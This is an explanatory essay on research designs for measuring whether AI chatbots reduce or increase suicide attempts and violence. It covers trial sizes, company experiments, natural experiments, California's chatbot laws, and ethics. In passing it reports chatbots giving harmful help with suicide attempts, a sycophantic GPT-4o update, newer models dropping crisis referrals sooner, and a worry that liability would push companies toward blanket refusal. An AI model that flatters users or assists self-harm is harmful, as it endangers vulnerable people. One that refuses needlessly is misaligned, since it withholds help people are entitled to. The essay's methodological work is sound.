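The example counts every suicide attempt equally, but some are far more dangerous than others. A chatbot that gives practical help with an attempt could make attempts deadlier as well as more common. Suppose 5% of attempts are normally fatal, rising to 10% among people who got harmful replies. If 5% of replies were harmful and these were spread evenly, there would still be about 112 fewer attempts, but deaths would rise from 250 to about 263. Whether the chatbot did more good than harm would then depend on whether researchers counted attempts or deaths.

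Combining suicide and violence in one total is harder because they have no shared unit. If a chatbot prevented 112 suicide attempts and led to 20 extra serious assaults, the total would be positive if an assault is as bad as an attempt, but negative if it is six times as bad. Health economists compare illnesses by estimating the years of healthy life lost to each, and they could do the same here. But that would ignore a moral difference many people care about, since the victim of an assault never chose to talk to the chatbot.

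People disagree about whether some outcomes of risky decisions, such as leaving a marriage, are good or bad, so researchers would have to know the details of each case before counting it as harm prevented or harm caused.

It is therefore better to estimate the net effect separately for each kind of harm, and to combine the estimates only with weights that readers can see and change. Researchers could use a rough N for suicide and test different guesses for the other values. They don't have even a rough N for violence, because OpenAI's October 2025 figures leave out users who plan to hurt someone else.

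## Studies that could measure the net effect

The biggest unknowns in any estimate of chatbots' net effect are how much helpful replies lower people's risk and how much harmful ones raise it. The most direct way to find out would be a randomised trial, in which researchers assign at-risk people by chance to a chatbot or to something else, such as their usual support, and count suicide attempts in each group. The comparison is fair as long as people stay in their assigned group and researchers are equally likely to learn of an attempt in either group. Nobody has run such a trial, mainly because it would need an enormous number of participants.

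### Why attempts take so many people

A standard formula gives the number of people needed in each group, n:

**n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²**

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of people who attempt suicide in the two groups. The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, so a chatbot with no effect would produce a "significant" result one time in 20. The 0.84 sets the power at 80%, which is the chance of detecting the effect if it is real. To detect a fall in attempts from 2.0% to 1.8%:

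**n = 7.84 × (0.0196 + 0.0177) / 0.000004 ≈ 73,000**

The largest of the main trials of mental health chatbots had 995 people in total. Halving the difference a trial needs to detect makes the trial about four times as large, and detecting a fall from 2.0% to 1.9% would take about 300,000 people per group. In the invented example in which 5% of at-risk users got harmful replies, attempts fell from 0.5% to about 0.489%, which would take about 6.1 million people per group to detect.

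Studies of more common outcomes need far fewer people. The effects in the table are invented, and its first row uses a version of the formula for average scores.

| Outcome | Effect to detect | People per group |
|---|---|---|
| Score for intent to act | d = 0.2 | 390 |
| Contacting a person or service within a week | 20% to 25% | 1,100 |
| Suicide attempt | 2.0% to 1.8% | 73,000 |
| Death by suicide | 0.10% to 0.09% | 1.5 million |

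### Outcomes that come before an attempt

Researchers could therefore ask people after the conversation how strongly they intend to act, whether they have contacted anyone, and whether they have put distance between themselves and anything they might use to carry out the plan. For *Seeking Late Night Life Lines*, Ajmani, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) surveyed 53 people who had turned to AI in a mental health crisis and interviewed 16 experts. They conclude that a responsible reply makes the person readier to take a positive step and less inclined to take a harmful one. A trial could also measure readiness to take a positive step and check a few days later whether the person took it.

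These outcomes are useful only if they predict behaviour. Researchers can check whether people who still intend to act when a conversation ends are more likely to attempt suicide later, as they were in the crisis-line research. It is harder to show that a reply which lowers intent also lowers attempts. A chatbot might get people to say they feel better without changing what they do that night. To rule this out, researchers would need at least one trial large enough to measure both intent and attempts, or many smaller trials whose results they could combine.

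The US crisis line shows how a promising early outcome can mislead. *The Impact of Suicide Hotlines on Health* (Hansen, Kannan and Zhang, 2026) compared states by how many calls their centres had failed to answer before the 988 number launched. The states that had missed the most calls improved the most and answered more calls, but their suicide deaths did not fall detectably. The estimates were precise enough to rule out even a modest short-term fall. The number of times a chatbot recommends a crisis line is weaker evidence than the number of calls answered, since many users never call.

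### Experiments inside a chatbot company

Only the largest chatbot companies have enough at-risk users for a trial that counts suicide attempts. Two groups of 73,000 would together equal about 12% of the 1.2 million people a week who, by OpenAI's 2025 figures, showed signs of suicidal planning or intent in conversations with ChatGPT.

A company could randomly assign these users to two styles of reply that clinicians consider equally acceptable. For example, when someone turns down a crisis line, one version could ask what makes it hard to call, while the other offers to help them write to a friend. Nepal and colleagues note that nobody has tested which way of continuing the conversation best helps people seek help. The experiment could make the chatbot safer, but because it would compare only the two styles, it wouldn't show whether the chatbot is better than no chatbot or how much damage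 harmful replies do.

The company would have to randomise people rather than conversations, or a returning user could get both styles. It would also have to follow everyone, including those who leave. *Hate in the Time of Algorithms* (2025), a large experiment on an online platform, counted people who left as spending zero time there. That is correct for time on the platform, but someone who stops using a chatbot can still attempt suicide. If one style drives away the angriest or most desperate users, comparing only those who remain will make that style look better than it is.

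OpenAI took part in a smaller experiment of this kind, reported in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), in which 981 people used different configurations of ChatGPT for 28 days. The trial measured loneliness, socialising, dependence and problematic use, but suicidal behaviour was not among its main outcomes. When OpenAI tested new models on real users, it reported only how the models replied, not what happened to the users.

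An ethics committee independent of the company should approve both styles in advance. A separate board should look at the results during the trial, with rules for when to stop it. The rules should account for repeated looks at the data, because each one is another chance for a false alarm. If the board looked five times and used the ordinary 5% threshold each time, it would have about a 14% chance of seeing a "significant" difference between two equally good styles. Trial designers usually deal with this by requiring stronger evidence at early looks, though a board might reasonably stop a trial for harm on weaker evidence than it would require for benefit.

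Outsiders also need access to the results. A company that controls the data could run ten experiments and publish only the one that makes its product look good. To prevent this, the company could register each trial publicly before starting it and let independent researchers analyse the data and publish whatever they find.

### Encouraging some people to use a chatbot

To compare a chatbot with no chatbot, researchers could randomly invite some people to use one and leave the others alone. Nobody has to use it or give it up, which makes the design easier to justify than forcing people into groups. Suppose that 60% of the invited people use the chatbot and 40% of the others do so anyway, and that 1.9% and 2.0% of the two groups attempt suicide. The invitation changed the attempt rate by 0.1 percentage points and changed use by 20 points, so the estimated effect of using the chatbot is

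**−0.1 / 0.2 = −0.5 percentage points**

This is the average effect on people who used the chatbot only because of the invitation. It doesn't cover people who would have used it anyway, who may include the heaviest users, or people who would never use it.

The calculation assumes that the invitation affects attempts only by changing who uses the chatbot. If the invitation includes a crisis number or makes people feel cared for, the estimate will count any effect of these on attempts as an effect of the chatbot. The calculation also assumes that the invitation doesn't discourage anyone from using the chatbot.

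*Directional AI Advice* reports a field experiment close to this design. It randomly offered patients a chatbot, but only 17% of those with access used it. At that rate of use, a trial would need about 2.6 million people per group to detect a fall in users' attempt rate from 2.0% to 1.8%.

Researchers can also pay or persuade people to stop using chatbots. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026), 306 people gave up AI for 14 days, and a control group of 319 gave it up for one day. The longer break made people less lonely and increased their contact with others, which is direct evidence about what some people do without a chatbot. But everyone in the trial had been willing to give up AI, and someone who relies on a chatbot to get through the night might refuse to take part. The trial also measured loneliness, which is a very different outcome from suicide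 attempts.

A third option is to give the comparison group something else to do. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) assigned people to talk to Replika or play word games for 21 days. The researchers asked participants not to tell the chatbot anything sensitive, which was sensible but excluded the conversations most relevant to harmful plans.

### Natural experiments

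Sometimes an outside event changes who can use a chatbot, or how it replies, for reasons unrelated to anyone's mental health. Researchers can then compare the people it affected with people it didn't. The usual method, difference-in-differences, subtracts one group's change from the other's. If emergency visits for self-harm fall from 100 to 90 a week in a region that gets a new model and from 100 to 96 in a region that doesn't, the estimated effect is six fewer visits a week. This assumes that visits would have changed by the same amount in both regions without the new model.

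| Event | Comparison | Main problems |
|---|---|---|
| Outage | Crisis contacts during the outage and at the same hours in other weeks | Outages are short, and users can switch to another chatbot |
| Model replacement | Users of the replaced model and other people, before and after | Losing a familiar model may itself upset people |
| Staged release | Places that get a feature early and places that get it late | Local events may affect only one of them |
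| Age limit | People just below and just above the age | Users lie about their age, and other things change at 18 |
| State law | That state and others, before and after | Companies may change their product everywhere |

No published study appears to have linked any of these events to crisis-line contacts, emergency visits or deaths. Researchers have used the same methods to measure other effects of AI, and anyone planning such a study can learn from the problems with that work.

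Italy's temporary ban on ChatGPT in 2023 worked like a long outage. *Beyond Code* (2025) estimates that Italian software developers' productivity fell by 8.7% immediately after the ban. Some developers probably evaded it with virtual private networks, which hide a user's location, so the true effect of losing ChatGPT may have been larger. If a third of users evade a ban, the measured effect will be only two thirds of the effect on those who lost access.

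The petition website Change.org released a writing tool in the United States, Britain and Canada 11 weeks before releasing it in Australia. *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (2025) used Australia as the comparison and found that the tool changed the petitions but not how well they did. A chatbot company could also release a new crisis feature region by region. If it chose the order of the regions at random, as Gould's team did with the training of crisis-line counsellors, the result would be nearly as trustworthy as a trial's.

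*Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (2026) checked its method by repeating the analysis with invented launch dates, when there should be no effect, and the estimates centred on zero. However, the main analysis ends six months after ChatGPT's launch, before most people had started using it. Later, Google also began to summarise answers in its search results and show Reddit threads more prominently, so the researchers did not attribute later changes to ChatGPT.

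Comparing users before and after a model is replaced is a difficult way to measure the net effect. OpenAI made GPT-5 the default in ChatGPT in August 2025, but *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) recounts that the company temporarily restored GPT-4o for paying users because so many people missed it. Some had described it as a companion or substitute therapist. The people most attached to GPT-4o could therefore get it back, and they probably differed from other users. If distress rose that month, it would also be unclear whether GPT-5's replies or the loss of GPT-4o had caused it. A trend with no comparison group is even weaker evidence. *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (2026) finds that Reddit posts about emotional engagement with ChatGPT began to rise in May 2024, shortly after GPT-4o came out, but it has no comparison group that kept the earlier model.

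Age limits let researchers compare 17- and 18-year-olds. Character.AI stopped under-18s from having open-ended chats with its characters on 25 November 2025. Turning 18 also changes other things, such as school and access to adult health services, so researchers should compare the gap between the two ages before and after that date. False ages make the effect of the limit harder to detect, and *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* (2026) reports that young people could easily sign up with one. A study should also look for harm from the limit itself. Users quoted in *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026) said that many teenagers used such apps for comfort and to get through hard moments, and that sudden bans took this away.

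### What California's laws could reveal

California's first companion-chatbot law, SB 243, took effect on 1 January 2026. It defines a companion chatbot as one that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over several conversations. According to *Adam's Law* (Eichen and Leong, 2026), this definition probably covers some general assistants. Operators must have a procedure for preventing suicide and self-harm content, and must refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service.

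Comparing suicides in California and other states before and after that date would probably reveal little. Companies often change a product everywhere at once, and some had already been making these referrals. ChatGPT, for example, suggested the 988 line to Sophie Rottenberg, who died almost a year before the law took effect.

From July 2027, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) requires companion chatbot operators to report each year how many crisis referrals they issued and to describe their procedures. The California Governor's Office expected the reporting rules to help policymakers understand how these chatbots affect mental health. But the reports may contain only the referral counts and procedures, so they will not include how many people used the chatbot, how many followed a referral or what happened to them. If a company's referrals double, it may have more users,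 more users in crisis or a detector that raises more false alarms.

The second law offers a better natural experiment. Adam's Law was signed in September 2026. From July 2027, it will by default limit children to one hour per session and two hours a day and switch off the chatbot's memory of earlier conversations, according to the text published by CalMatters (2026). Only a parent can change these settings. Researchers could measure how the gap in outcomes between Californians just under and just over 18 changes after July 2027, then subtract the change in the same gap in another state. This would remove influences that affect all teenagers or all Californians equally. Companies could still spoil the comparison by banning children or applying the limits to everyone.

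Adam's Law also requires operators to keep some conversations about self-harm for at least three years and to pay for independent audits. For existing chatbots, the first audit is due by 2029. But the audit reports sent to the state's Attorney General are confidential, and the public gets only a summary. The law gives outside researchers no right to the data.

### Linking chatbot use to health records

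Surveys miss people who have died or stopped replying. Glasner and colleagues got no follow-up answers from 50 of their 133 users with suicidal thoughts. A trial that lost a similar share of people could easily miss a difference of 0.2 percentage points, or even show it in the wrong direction. Hospital and death records avoid much of this problem, though they miss attempts that never reach a hospital.

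With users' permission, researchers could link chatbot accounts to these records and compare users with similar people who don't use chatbots. No published study appears to have done this for suicide attempts. The closest work links chats to questionnaires. In *Depression Symptoms and Relational Patterns in 187k ChatGPT Histories* (2026), people with higher depression scores discussed mental health in 5.7% of their conversations, compared with 3.1% for other people. These figures don't show whether the conversations helped.

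Comparisons between users and non-users are valid only if the two groups have no important unmeasured differences. This is doubtful because distress leads people to chatbots. The review *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health* cites a large study in which depression and anxiety predicted later dependence on AI.

*Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tried to deal with this by matching 3,451 Replika users on Reddit to similar Reddit users who used other chatbots, voice assistants or no AI. The study collected the Replika users' posts from a year before to a year after they first took part in a Replika forum. After joining in, they wrote more about loneliness, depression and suicidal thoughts than the comparison groups did. This is a warning sign, but matching can't account for what people never posted. Someone who downloads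 Replika after a divorce might write about loneliness with or without the app, and a forum about companionship may encourage people to discuss such feelings.

### Comparing people with themselves

Another design compares each person with themselves at two times, so that differences between people don't affect the comparison. Researchers would check whether each person who attempted suicide used a chatbot on the day before the attempt and on the same weekday a week earlier. People who used it on both days or neither don't affect the odds ratio. If 150 people used it only on the day before the attempt and 50 only on the earlier day, the odds ratio is 150 / 50 = 3.

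The person's age, personality and long-term illness are the same on both days, so they cannot explain the difference. But a break-up the day before could send someone to a chatbot and also raise their risk, giving a ratio of 3 even if the chatbot did nothing or helped a little. Researchers could reduce this problem by looking only at days when people disclosed suicidal thoughts and comparing the kinds of reply they got. Even then, worse crises might lead to worse replies. No published study appears to have used this design for chatbots and suicide attempts.

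Following the same people over time has a similar weakness. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed companion-chatbot users twice and found that sustained companionship was associated with lower well-being, partly because people spent less time with others. Something else in their lives could have caused both changes.

### Why national suicide figures can't settle it

About 49,000 Americans died by suicide in 2023, according to *Suicide-Related Responses From AI Chatbots Through Application Programming Interfaces and Consumer-Facing Apps*. Even if the risk stayed the same, chance alone would typically move the yearly total by about 220. If chatbots prevented or caused 200 deaths a year, nobody could detect the effect from the total. Changes in the economy, drug use and access to firearms could each have a larger effect.

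Researchers disagree even about the 988 crisis line's effect, despite its known launch date and call counts. They estimated the 11% drop in young people's suicides (95% confidence interval 8.7% to 13.1%, according to AJMC, 2026) by comparing deaths with earlier trends, which the pandemic made harder to judge. When they left out the pandemic years, they still found fewer deaths than expected, according to Scientific American.

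Hansen and colleagues found no such benefit when they compared states. Both results may be partly right, because a comparison between states can't detect a benefit that reached all states equally, such as that of an easily remembered number. Hansen and colleagues' result still weakens the case that 988 caused the whole 11% drop. Chatbots would be harder to study this way because their use grew gradually everywhere.

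### Violence

Serious attacks are much rarer than suicide attempts. If one in 10,000 people who tell a chatbot about violent thoughts later committed a serious attack, a trial would need about 470,000 such people per group to detect a halving of that rate, and about 15 million to detect a 10% fall. Natural experiments are little better, since a single mass shooting can change a region's figures for the year.

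Researchers could instead measure how angry people are after the conversation, whether they still mean to confront the person, and whether they have told anyone else. They could also count more common, less serious events, such as threats, breaches of restraining orders and hospital visits for injuries from assaults. Many people will not admit to a violent plan, but a survey can ask indirectly. Half of the participants, chosen at random, say how many of four harmless statements are true of them, and the other half get the same four plus one about planning to hurt someone. If the averages are 2.00 and 2.03, about 3% of people had such a plan, and nobody has had to say whether they were one of them. The harmless statements add a lot of random variation, so the survey has to be large.

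Studies could also measure hateful posts. *Celebrity messages reduce online hate and limit its spread* (2026) reports an experiment that measured what people posted, so it did not rely on their honesty. The researchers also checked whether treated users' accounts became inaccessible more often than others', and found almost no difference. But most people who post hate never attack anyone, and a man who plans to hurt his brother may post nothing. A drop in any of these outcomes should not be counted as attacks prevented unless researchers can show that the outcome predicts attacks.

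### The dispute over ethics and privacy

Critics of such experiments can point out that someone in crisis is in no state to read a consent form. Showing one might make the person stop talking, but skipping it would mean the company was experimenting on people in crisis without their consent. One group might also get the worse reply for months before anyone noticed.

But companies already change how chatbots treat these people, without comparison groups. When a company gives everyone a new reply style at once, people face the same uncertainty as in an experiment, but nobody learns which style was better. OpenAI released its sycophantic update to GPT-4o in April 2025 without a trial of its effects on people with delusions. In tests by Nepal and colleagues, newer models stopped making referrals sooner than the models they replaced. Morrin and colleagues call for studies that follow people over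 time and relate harm to the dates of model updates.

This is a good argument for comparing two styles that clinicians would accept. It does not justify testing a reply that clinicians expect to be worse, because researchers should not take risks without asking just because companies do. Careful research also has precedents, such as the Australian trials that recruited people with suicidal thoughts and gave some of them a sham app. A company could ask for consent when people create an account, long before any crisis, and let them withdraw at any time. People who agree may differ from those who refuse, so the results might not apply to users who hide their plans.

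Linking chats to medical records also risks a leak that could expose someone's suicidal thoughts to an employer or a violent partner. Removing names is not enough, because a stranger might be able to identify people from the events they describe. Some of the people who gave their logs to Moore and colleagues came through journalists who had already checked such events. It would be safer for the company to withhold the text and send a health agency only coded identities and the reply style each person got. The agency could then return only the number of attempts in each group. Even this requires a real name or another identifier that matches the medical records, which many chatbot accounts lack.

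Companies also have a reason not to study the net effect, because a finding of harm could be used against them in court. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, argues that one proposal's penalties of $100,000 per violation would lead companies to remove content about suicide and just refer people to crisis lines. It also suggests that there may be dozens of unobserved good outcomes for every suicide or case of AI psychosis, but gives no measurement to support that ratio. A company that believes the ratio is right would have much to gain from letting independent researchers check it.
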